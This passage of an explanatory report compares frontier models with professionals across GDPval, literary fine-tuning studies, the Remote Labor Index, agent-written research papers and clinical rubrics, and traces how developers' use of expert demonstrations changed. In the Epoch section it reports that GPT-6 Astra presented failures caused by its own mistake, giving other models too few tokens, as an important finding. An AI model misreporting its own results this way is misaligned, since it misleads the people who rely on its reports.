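The formula adds the full time a professional would need to do the task whenever the model's work falls short, even though nearly half of the GPT-5 outputs that lost the comparison were usable. Repairing the file would often be quicker. The study did not measure repairs, but if they took a hypothetical average of one hour, the expected time with GPT-5 would fall from 360 minutes to 150.

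### No professional edited the model's work

In GDPval, professionals made their files without seeing the model's, and judges compared the two versions without changing either. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% therefore does not show whether professionals could improve the model's work by revising it, as an accountant might revise a spreadsheet.

Some of the evidence suggests that professionals could have improved the models' work, at least in 2025. An accountant who notices that a required table is missing can add it, and anyone can delete a stray black square. Even the judge who admired GPT-5.2's layout told OpenAI that it still had "some minor errors to correct". But finding a fault does not guarantee a better answer, and in the medical trials doctors with access to a model did not outscore it.

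GDPval did not test whether professionals can improve on a model's answer, but the same judges and tasks could be used to do so. A professional would edit the model's file, and a judge would compare the edited version with the original without knowing which was which. Researchers would have to report clear wins separately from ties, because a professional who returned every file unchanged would score 100% on wins or ties.

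The professionals' existing files look less useful as demonstrations with each new model. Each file costs about $361 on average in a professional's time at median US wages, yet most are no better than what GPT-5.5 produces in one attempt. A developer could keep only the files that beat the model, but judges disagree so often that identifying them would take more than one verdict per file.

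## Literary writing, where training on authors' books changed the experts' verdict

A developer whose demonstrators write no better than the model can look for better demonstrators. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, did something close to this with literary prose. They compared GPT-4o's prose with that of writers from leading graduate programmes, both before and after fine-tuning the model on the complete works of well-known authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writing at first, but leaned towards the model's after the fine-tuning.

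### Fifty authors to imitate

The human competitors were 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. They were aged 25 to 35, and most had published fiction in literary magazines.

The writers imitated 50 authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney, 34 of whom have won at least one major prize. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts in total. For each author, a writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage, then wrote a new version of that passage in at most 450 words. One summary describes a scene from Ottessa Moshfegh's *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, in which the narrator records the television news on September 11 and keeps watching a woman leap from the North Tower. The writers earned $75 per excerpt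 and had no time limit.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the models under two conditions. In the first, they used prompting alone, giving GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the writers. In the second, they chose 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each one's books. Each copy produced one excerpt, which they paired with each of the three human versions, for 90 pairs.

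The 28 writers also served as expert judges, though never of their own work. Another 516 college-educated readers, recruited online, judged the same pairs of excerpts. No judge knew which excerpts came from a model. To assess quality, judges read two excerpts and chose the better-written one. To assess style, they also read the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it.

### What the odds ratios mean

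Chakrabarty and colleagues report the preferences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If judges choose the model's excerpt with probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the odds for the human excerpt are $(1-p)/p$. The odds ratio divides the model's odds by the human's:

$$OR = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

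A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 favours the human. Because of the square, the ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If judges choose the model's excerpt 60 times in 100, the odds ratio is 2.25, although they choose it only one and a half times as often as the human one. The table converts each ratio into the approximate share of choices that went to the model:

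| Model | Judges | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: chose the model | Style: odds ratio | Style: chose the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained writers | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| Prompted | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Trained writers | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

The trained writers judged quality almost three to one against the models before fine-tuning, but modestly preferred the fine-tuned model. Their judgment of style reversed much more decisively.

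Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report larger percentages for the same experiment, counting each pair once by the majority vote of its three expert judges. Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of pairs when the model was prompted, and the model's writing in 62.2% after it was fine-tuned. Majority voting magnifies a preference, so if three judges each independently choose the human excerpt 73.5% of the time, the majority chooses it about 83% of the time.

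The two conditions differ in more than the training, since the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered all 50 authors. But the choice of model doesn't explain the reversal. Expert judges preferred prompted GPT-4o's excerpts in only 12% of comparisons, and fine-tuning raised that share about fivefold.

The experts' preference on quality is still the least secure of the results for the fine-tuned model, because it depends on only 30 excerpts. The model won 56 of the 90 pairs. If it had written poor excerpts for four of the authors, and lost all three comparisons for each instead of winning them, it would have won 44, slightly fewer than half. Chakrabarty and colleagues do report that the effects hold up across authors, and the experts' verdict on style has a much wider margin, at 73 of 90 pairs.

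### How a novel becomes a set of demonstrations

Training required prompts paired with answers, but novels contain no prompts, so the researchers had to create them. They cut each book into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. Each prompt combined a description with an instruction to write in the author's style, and the author's own passage was the answer to imitate. The researchers left the passage that the model would later have to write out of the training data.

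Training on an author's books is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the novelist as the demonstrator. The model can learn a lot from a distinctive author's prose because it is full of words the model was unlikely to choose. One expert praised the version trained on Tony Tulathimutte's books for its idiosyncratic voice and internet slang, whereas a prompted GPT-4o tends to be polite.

On average, the fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as the prompts. Tulathimutte had published two books, while 22 of Haruki Murakami's were used, but across the authors the improvement was unrelated to the amount of text.

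Training a model cost a median of $81 per author. At $75 per excerpt, the trained writers would earn about $25,000 for 100,000 words, so Chakrabarty and colleagues put the saving at 99.7%. That figure counts only the model's computing costs, not the human work of turning short excerpts into a publishable book. A developer in another field would also have to pay for examples of expert work to train on. In this case, the novelists had already written them, and anyone could buy them as e-books.

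### The best practitioners as demonstrators

The professionals in the medical and office tests were qualified and often very experienced, but nobody had selected them as the best in their fields. Their losses to models therefore do not show that the best practitioners have nothing left to teach a model. In the experiment with authors' books, the two groups had separate roles, with trained writers competing against a model that had learned from the books of much more accomplished writers.

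A model can then overtake its competitors by imitation without writing as well as the famous authors it imitates. Suppose that on a ten-point scale the prompted model writes at level 4, the trained writers at 6 and the famous authors at 9. If the model imitates the trained writers, it can reach 6 at most. If it imitates the famous authors instead, it overtakes the trained writers once it gets more than two-fifths of the way from 4 to 9.

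Nobody knows how close the fine-tuned model's excerpts came to the authors' originals in quality, because judges never compared the two. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that they left out this comparison because the judges might have read the originals before or found them online.

The experiment also doesn't show how much it mattered that the training books were by excellent writers. Chatbots have recognisable habits, and training on almost any human prose might weaken them. Detection software flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Readers tended to rate prompted excerpts lower when the software judged them more machine-like, and the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of that link. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it. So part of the improvement probably came from removing faults that a competent but undistinguished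 writer would also have avoided.

Fine-tuning another copy of GPT-4o on the trained writers' own stories would separate these explanations. If that copy learned to write just as they do, it should win about half of its comparisons with them, and the copies trained on famous authors won only about 58% on quality. The experiment didn't include such a copy in either condition, so it shows that human demonstrations greatly improved GPT-4o's prose, but not that the demonstrations had to come from prize-winning authors.

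Fine-tuning sometimes produced ungrammatical sentences or small inconsistencies, so the researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar, typos, awkward constructions and lapses of logic in the fine-tuned excerpts before anyone judged them. They also generated a new excerpt whenever one left out part of the required content or copied the original. These steps could also have contributed a meaningful share of the fine-tuned excerpts' lead, which was only eight points over an even split.

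### Writers who edited the models' paragraphs

None of the trained writers in that experiment tried to improve a model's excerpt. In an earlier study, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 professional writers with similar backgrounds edited 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B to improve them. These were leading models in 2024 but are long out of date.

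The paragraphs averaged 205 words and answered questions that the researchers derived from published writing, mostly *New Yorker* fiction. The models were prompted to be original and avoid clichés, but the writers still made about eight edits per paragraph. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary explanation for 18% and clichés for 17%.

Some edits only simplified the language. One writer changed a model's numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" to numbers that stared back. Other edits filled in what the model had left vague. A model described a pause as "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them". The writer described it as time to think of what to say, and explained the silence by adding that the woman had not told the others her boyfriend was black.

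To test the edits, 12 of the same writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original, a writer's edit and a model's edit. They did not know which was which, and nobody ranked a paragraph they had seen before. Three writers judged each set, giving 600 rankings. The writer's edit came first in 65% of them, so the judges preferred it to the original at least 65% of the time. The original came last in 60%.

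In this study, the experts improved the models' writing by revising it, as the physicians did with answers from 2024 models. The study includes no models as recent as those whose answers the physicians failed to improve.

The judges came from the same group as the editors, so they may have shared tastes that other readers lack. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1. General readers did not take part, but in the imitation experiment they slightly preferred the quality of the prompted models' prose to that of trained writers, so they might have seen less need for the edits.

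In half of the sets, the model chose which phrases to change, and in the other half it rewrote the phrases that a writer had marked. Both kinds of model edit had an average rank of 1.99, behind the writers' versions at about 1.5 and ahead of the originals at about 2.5. Knowing where an expert saw a fault therefore gave the model no measurable advantage. The writers ranked higher because they wrote better replacements, particularly where a paragraph needed specific detail.

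The prompts for the model editors contained 25 examples of the writers' own edits for each type of fault. The models' edited versions beat the unedited originals, so the writers' edits were useful as demonstrations even without fine-tuning. The edits were also cheap, at $4 a paragraph. Writers earned $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours. A new excerpt in the imitation experiment cost $75, although those excerpts were often longer and required more invention.

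### Short excerpts, borrowed styles and matters of taste

Both studies used short texts, which left much of a novelist's work untested. A 450-word passage, however convincing its style, cannot show whether a writer or model can plan a novel, develop a character over 300 pages or prepare an ending. In the imitation experiment, the writers and models did not have to decide what happened, because the summary they were given supplied the plot. Chakrabarty and Dhillon accept that their conclusions do not extend to long texts.

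The imitation task also favoured the fine-tuned model. Its training data excluded the test passage but included the rest of the author's work, so the copy that had to write Moshfegh's September 11 scene could learn from the rest of the same novel. The human writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they remembered from their own reading. They could choose which authors to imitate, but their programmes mainly train them to find their own voice, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon concede that the writers may not be very good mimics. This weakens the result on style more than the result on quality. But writers who struggle to imitate someone else may also write worse sentences while trying, so the quality comparison does not measure them at their best.

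Developers of medical or legal chatbots aren't usually trying to imitate one particular physician or lawyer. The closest equivalent to the experiment would be to train a model on hundreds of answers by a few outstanding practitioners, then test it against ordinary practitioners. Outstanding practitioners would be harder to identify than outstanding fiction writers, because publishers, critics and prize juries have already done much of the selection in fiction.

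Literary quality is a matter of taste, and the results depended heavily on who was judging. Expert judges and general readers read the same pairs of excerpts, but the experts chose the prompted models' excerpts for quality 27% of the time and the general readers 57% of the time. A developer who relied on general readers would have concluded that trained writers were already losing to the models before any fine-tuning.

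The two groups gave different reasons. General readers tended to reward prose that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, particular images and whether a passage explained too much. Experts also agreed with one another considerably more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts' agreement about quality was between 0.41 and 0.67, and general readers' was between 0.07 and 0.22.

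In interviews after the experiment, 21 of the writers learned which of the excerpts they had preferred came from a model. One said she had looked mainly for readability and worried that she had passed over more unusual writing for something easier. If other judges did the same, the fine-tuned model may have won some comparisons because its prose was easier to read. But the judges chose before they knew the source, and a writer who has just learned that she preferred a model's writing has a motive to find fault with her earlier criteria.

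Both studies tested models from 2024, and newer ones may write better without special training. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a storytelling tool developed with writers, says that models' apparent creative writing skills improve with new releases. Chakrabarty and colleagues support their findings with a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's. General readers had chosen the prompted 2024 models' prose 57% of the time, but the passages and readers were different, so the two figures do not show a trend. The quiz also did not test whether trained writers, who rejected the prompted 2024 prose by almost three to one, would still reject a 2026 model's, or whether they could improve it by editing.

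## Work on which professionals still do better

In GDPval's comparisons of office work, GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional 84.9% of the time. On paid freelance projects such as animations, floor plans and jewellery designs, it did so only 6.3% of the time. Models have also done poorly on two unpublished research questions and on five clinical scenarios written by doctors. The freelance projects are the best evidence that professionals still do better at some work. The clinical scenarios are much weaker evidence, because no doctor competed with the models.

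### Freelance projects and the client's standard

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It contains 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork had already completed. The freelancers sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each sample included the brief, the files needed for the job and the finished work.

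The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less. The average price was $633 and the median $200. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involved physical work, conversations with a client or a wait before anyone could judge the result.

The brief and files go to an AI agent, which is a model that works in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. An evaluator compares the agent's work with the freelancer's and gives it a rating from 1 to 3. A rating of 1 means that a reasonable client would not accept the work, because it satisfies the brief less well than the freelancer's or is of much lower quality. A rating of 2 means that it satisfies the brief equally well and the client would accept it. A rating of 3 means that it is also better overall. If $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the numbers of projects with each rating, the automation rate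 is

$$A = \frac{n_2 + n_3}{n_1 + n_2 + n_3}$$

This measure, like GDPval's rate of wins or ties, is the share of cases in which the model's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues had also tried a separate rubric for each project, but found that a design could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards.

At launch, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. By mid-2026 the highest rate was 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The table combines its results with older scores from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard and sets them beside the GDPval results:

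| Model | Remote Labor Index: automation rate | GDPval: wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | – |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. At that point, evaluators had scored only 218 of its projects, because the US government had restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the rest, its rate would have been 14.6%. GPT-6 Astra came out later, so the best current rate may be higher.

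The rise since launch is due partly to better models and partly to the extra resources the agents were given. The agents originally had a budget of $30 per project. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed most models $50 and Fable 5 $150, because Fable 5 costs more to run. It also gave them up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The Center found that this criticism improved the results, but did not report by how much.

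Unlike the judges in GDPval, the evaluators know which work is the freelancer's, and this could bias them against the models. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but they could agree that often by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time, since both would reject nearly everything.

Many of the faults are easy to see, however. In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. In another, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

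A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it to catch that substitution. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to do this and adjusted it to match the human evaluators' acceptance rate on earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for the evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. The Center for AI Safety attributes the inflated scores to the fact that the judge, like the agents it grades, is poor at using professional software.

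No freelancer tried to repair an agent's work. A missing file or a crude prong looks easy to fix, but starting again might be quicker than repairing a misshapen 3D model.

### Two research papers that their reviewers rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the findings. For each paper, one author then reviewed the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

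The personas paper is about how language models represent the characters they can adopt and how well people can control them. The data-shift paper covers models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model relied on.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 for calls to the model, further credit for computing hardware and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering themselves, searching the literature, repairing servers that kept crashing and running hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators beforehand whether the agents would run into errors they could not resolve, and nine of the eleven who answered expected that they would.

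The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper got 2 and the data-shift paper got 1.

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found the experiments bizarre and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. The agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied, it gave little justification for its small training set, and one of its measures might have been circular. He also complained that heavy hedging often obscured what the agent had done and found.

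In the data-shift paper, the agent tested a few of the model's internal signals, found that they did not work, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also found that the paper added little to earlier work and included too much irrelevant engineering detail.

Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. The agent's personas paper cited 16 works and had no figures in its main text, while the researchers' version cited 52 and had 15 figures.

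The agents' logs show how they arrived at such weak papers. Each agent first tested its most ambitious idea on a small dataset, dropped it when the test failed, and was left with its least interesting idea. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents finished with time to spare and more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Each agent could also send drafts to another AI agent that acted as a referee. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the referee never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the human reviewers' objections, including that the traits were hand-picked and that a few failed signals did not justify a general conclusion. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but did not rethink the experiments.

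Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might be useful for training better research agents. But both papers deserved rejection, so the researchers can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or would have rejected anything.

The human reviews have weaknesses too. Africa and Nguyen are among the study's authors, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work, though they could not release the agent's version of the paper that was still unpublished.

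The original researchers had also worked on their questions for months. Nobody asked a human researcher to answer either question in six days, so the study compares the agents with the standard of a top conference rather than with people working under the same limits. Still, lack of time doesn't easily explain the failures of agents that stopped early. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and saw nearly all the same failures.

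The agents' literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who also found some of the minor results interesting. One of these was that training a model to imitate only the style of harmful answers did not cause broader misbehavior.

### Five clinical scenarios with no physician's score

Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five scenarios, each written by a clinician in the relevant specialty. In one, a patient at a hospital with no vascular surgeon has a burst main artery in the abdomen, and the doctor has to decide quickly about a transfer. Each scenario has a rubric of 25 to 62 criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A model's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

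Claude averaged 47%, GPT-5.4 38% and Gemini 37%. Of the 108 critical criteria, 55 (51%) were met by none of the three models. In a patient admitted with heart failure, a blood marker of fluid overload had fallen from 1240 to 680, but no model used this as evidence that the overload was improving. In the transfer case, no model clearly stated that staff should not attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stopped on the way.

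One scenario accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that all three models missed. The patient is pregnant with twins and has severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that raises blood pressure in pregnancy. The models ruled out the drug labetalol because of the asthma, but the rubric required them to weigh its benefits against that risk. If several other criteria depended on the same decision, one mistake would have failed them all. Without this scenario, all three models missed 22 of 70 critical criteria, or 31%, and their average scores rise to between 45% and 56%.

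Ismail and colleagues draw attention to what they call an inversion of clinical priority, in which models meet the trivial criteria and miss the critical ones. Their counts support only part of this claim:

| Criteria | Number | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial (weight 1) | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Intermediate (weights 3 and 4) | 65 | 26% | 35% | 43% |
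| Critical (weight 5) | 108 | 32% | 32% | 42% |

The models did about as well on the critical criteria as on the intermediate ones, and Gemini did slightly better. The inversion therefore depends on ten trivial criteria.

The study also can't show that doctors do better. The clinician who wrote each scenario drafted an ideal answer, and the rubric was based on that answer, so the answer is bound to meet the criteria. No other physician attempted the scenarios. A second clinician checked each rubric, which makes eccentric criteria less likely, but it is easier to agree that a point belongs in an answer than to think of it.

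Another doctor might well have missed many of the points. In HealthBench Professional, specialists with unlimited time averaged 43.7 out of 100 on rubrics written by other physicians. This shows that qualified specialists can score in this range, though it does not predict how doctors would do on the five scenarios, because the two scoring systems differ.

Scores were also bound to be low because Ismail and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the three models averaged below 60%. The models had to answer in one reply, without search or other tools. Ismail and colleagues call the work a pilot and say that five scenarios are too few for statistical conclusions about which model is best. The pilot is useful because it identified specific things the models left out, such as the falling blood marker, that a specialist reading the answer might be able to add.

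### Explanations for the difference

These three sets of tasks differ in several ways from those on which models lead:

| Test | Professional's time | Work to deliver | Standard for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | No limit | Chat reply | Physicians' rubric, also used to score other specialists |
| GDPval | 7 hours on average | Mostly office files | A professional's file, in a blind comparison |
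| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours on average | Designs, videos, 3D models and other files | A freelancer's work, known to the evaluator |
| Research questions | Months | Paper and code | Original author's judgement |
| Clinical scenarios | Not reported | One written reply | Rubric based on the clinician's own answer |

Length does not seem to be the main obstacle for models on the freelance projects, even though these took people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by the hours a freelancer had needed, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Models still fail at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and they finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Length may matter more within office work, since the 2025 models did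 worse on GDPval's longer tasks.

Missing context doesn't explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index either. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) describe the tasks in both benchmarks as well defined and relatively self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues took each brief from the freelancer who had done the job, to make sure it contained enough information.

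There is better evidence that models struggle when they have to decide for themselves what good work requires. The research agents knew the question but had to choose which experiments would answer it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a similar pattern from tests that Epoch AI staff ran on their own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the rubric items that Epoch applies to its employees. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

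In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Epoch has since tested six newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

Epoch's results come from a single organisation, and its choice of tasks lowers the average. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. This leaves only tasks that models have not yet mastered.

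When the Remote Labor Index launched, the projects that AI agents completed successfully were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Many of the others required an agent to operate design software and notice when the result looked wrong. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the failures were of poor quality, often looking amateurish or childlike, and 35.7% were incomplete.

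Having to produce many files may make a task harder for models. In 14.8% of the failures, parts of the work were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. But the most common fault was poor quality, which can occur even in a single image. None of these studies reports success rates by number of files, so the effect of that number is only a conjecture.

The evidence is mixed on whether giving models more chances to revise improves their work. A critic improved the agents' freelance work, but fifteen rounds of reviews did not fix the research papers. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that an agent can add a missing file without changing its plan but has to start again if an experiment is badly designed. In the clinical scenarios, the models had one attempt and no tools, and they might have scored higher if they had been able to search and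 revise.

Fable 5's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index is 15.8%, far below what a second freelancer, as good as the first, would score on the same jobs. Evaluators would prefer the first freelancer's work about half the time, so the second's automation rate would be about 50%, or somewhat higher with ties. Comparing Fable 5 with 100%, the rate the first freelancer's work would get if compared with itself, makes the professionals' lead look larger.

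GPT-5.5 did much better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. Both compare a model's work with a single professional's, so that can't explain the difference. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index knew which work was the freelancer's, which may have lowered GPT-5.5's score, but bias alone is unlikely to account for a gap of almost 79 points.

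## How developers' use of expert-written answers has changed since 2022

Developers can pay experts to write finished answers, set problems, choose between a model's answers, correct those answers, or write the criteria for marking them. In 2022 OpenAI started with written answers. By 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model to solve competition mathematics without any demonstrations. In their papers, developers attribute the change to cost and speed as well as quality. The change began while physicians and professional writers could still improve on models' answers.

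### Thirteen thousand demonstrations for InstructGPT

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models by training GPT-3 on contractors' demonstrations and rankings. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They screened for the ability to spot harmful text and sensitivity to the preferences of different groups, but not for knowledge of medicine or law. At first the contractors also had to write the requests, because people rarely sent GPT-3 instructions. Later, most requests came from users of an early InstructGPT model.

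The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked several answers to each of another 33,000. The rankings trained a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The reward model then scored the answers to a final set of 31,000 prompts, which needed no human work.

Contractors preferred the model trained on the demonstrations to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, and the resulting models won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the model trained on demonstrations. The public collections favoured tasks with short, easily checked answers, while most users wanted longer texts or ideas.

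Rankings then added a good deal more. The finished InstructGPT model won 73% of its comparisons with the model trained on demonstrations alone.

### Meta stops collecting written answers

Meta began the same way with the chat version of Llama 2. According to the company's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), the developers set aside millions of examples from outside sources and had data vendors' annotators write better ones, stopping after 27,540.

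Meta's developers had compared 180 of the written answers with the fine-tuned model's own, and were surprised to find that the model's were "often competitive" with the annotators'. They then had annotators spend more of their effort judging answers. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose the better one, and Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons. That total exaggerates the contrast with InstructGPT, because ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs at once. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts, which gives between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

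The 180 examples are weak evidence about what experts can do. A model that imitates its annotators well writes about as well as they do on average, so the check mainly shows that the fine-tuning worked. The requests were also general. In one published example, the annotator wrote a poem for memorising the first ten chemical elements. The check resembles an unaided comparison and does not show whether the annotators could have improved the model's answers by editing them.

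*Llama 2* explains the change by both cost and quality. Many of the developers initially preferred written answers, but they found reinforcement learning highly effective for the money and time it took. The developers also point out that even proficient annotators write unevenly, and that a model learns their poor answers along with their good ones. They expect annotators to be more consistent when comparing two answers, and to be able to recognise answers better than any they could write themselves.

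Judging answers also has limits. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they had found one answer significantly better, but 54.7% of the time, little better than chance, when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Meta also had to keep collecting comparisons of its latest models' answers, because those answers changed as the chat model improved, and a reward model that had not been trained on the new kind of answer could quickly lose accuracy.

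### Llama 3 learns from its own answers

By 2024 Meta was using Llama 3 to write much of its own fine-tuning data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the best. The model then trains on that answer as it would on one written by a person.

Linguists and native speakers supplied 2.4% of the examples in the fine-tuning data for languages other than English. Existing language datasets supplied 44.2%, 34.6% were translations of maths and reasoning examples that the model had generated, and 18.8% came from rejection sampling.

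For mathematics, Meta asked people for problems that required skills Llama 3 lacked, and the model then wrote step-by-step solutions. Meta kept the solutions that reached the correct answer and passed further checks on their steps. Its stated reason for generating solutions was that few existing ones spell out every step. For long documents, Meta considered it largely impractical to have people write examples because of the tedious reading involved, so an earlier version of Llama 3 wrote the questions, answers and summaries.

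Training on filtered model output can hurt performance if the filter is too strict. Meta at first kept only coding answers that earlier versions of Llama 3 had given full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed answers to the hardest prompts. Meta restored the scores by revising some of those answers until they passed.

People did more of the work when Meta taught Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine. At each step of a conversation, an annotator chose the better of two messages from the model. If both had major problems, the annotator edited one, and the conversation continued from the corrected version. Meta had first trained the model on generated examples so that the annotators would have less to correct. As the model improved, Meta moved the annotators from single questions up to data analysis in several steps.

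In this procedure, people do much the same thing as in a revision test, but only when they have already found a serious fault in both answers. This makes sense for a developer, because it avoids both the expense of rewriting good answers and the risk of making them worse.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained without demonstrations

DeepSeek went further and trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company suspected human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. People's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that help a model reach the right answer.

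Training began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text. Each step used 32 questions in mathematics, programming, science or logic, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. It was instructed to follow a fixed template, with its reasoning first and then its final answer. A program compared final answers to maths problems with the known answers and ran code for programming problems on a set of tests. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format.

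DeepSeek then compared each reward $r_i$ with the rewards of all 16 answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive $A_i$ and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose all 16 answers follow the format, so the format reward cancels out, and four are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

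After 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average contestant's score. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches.

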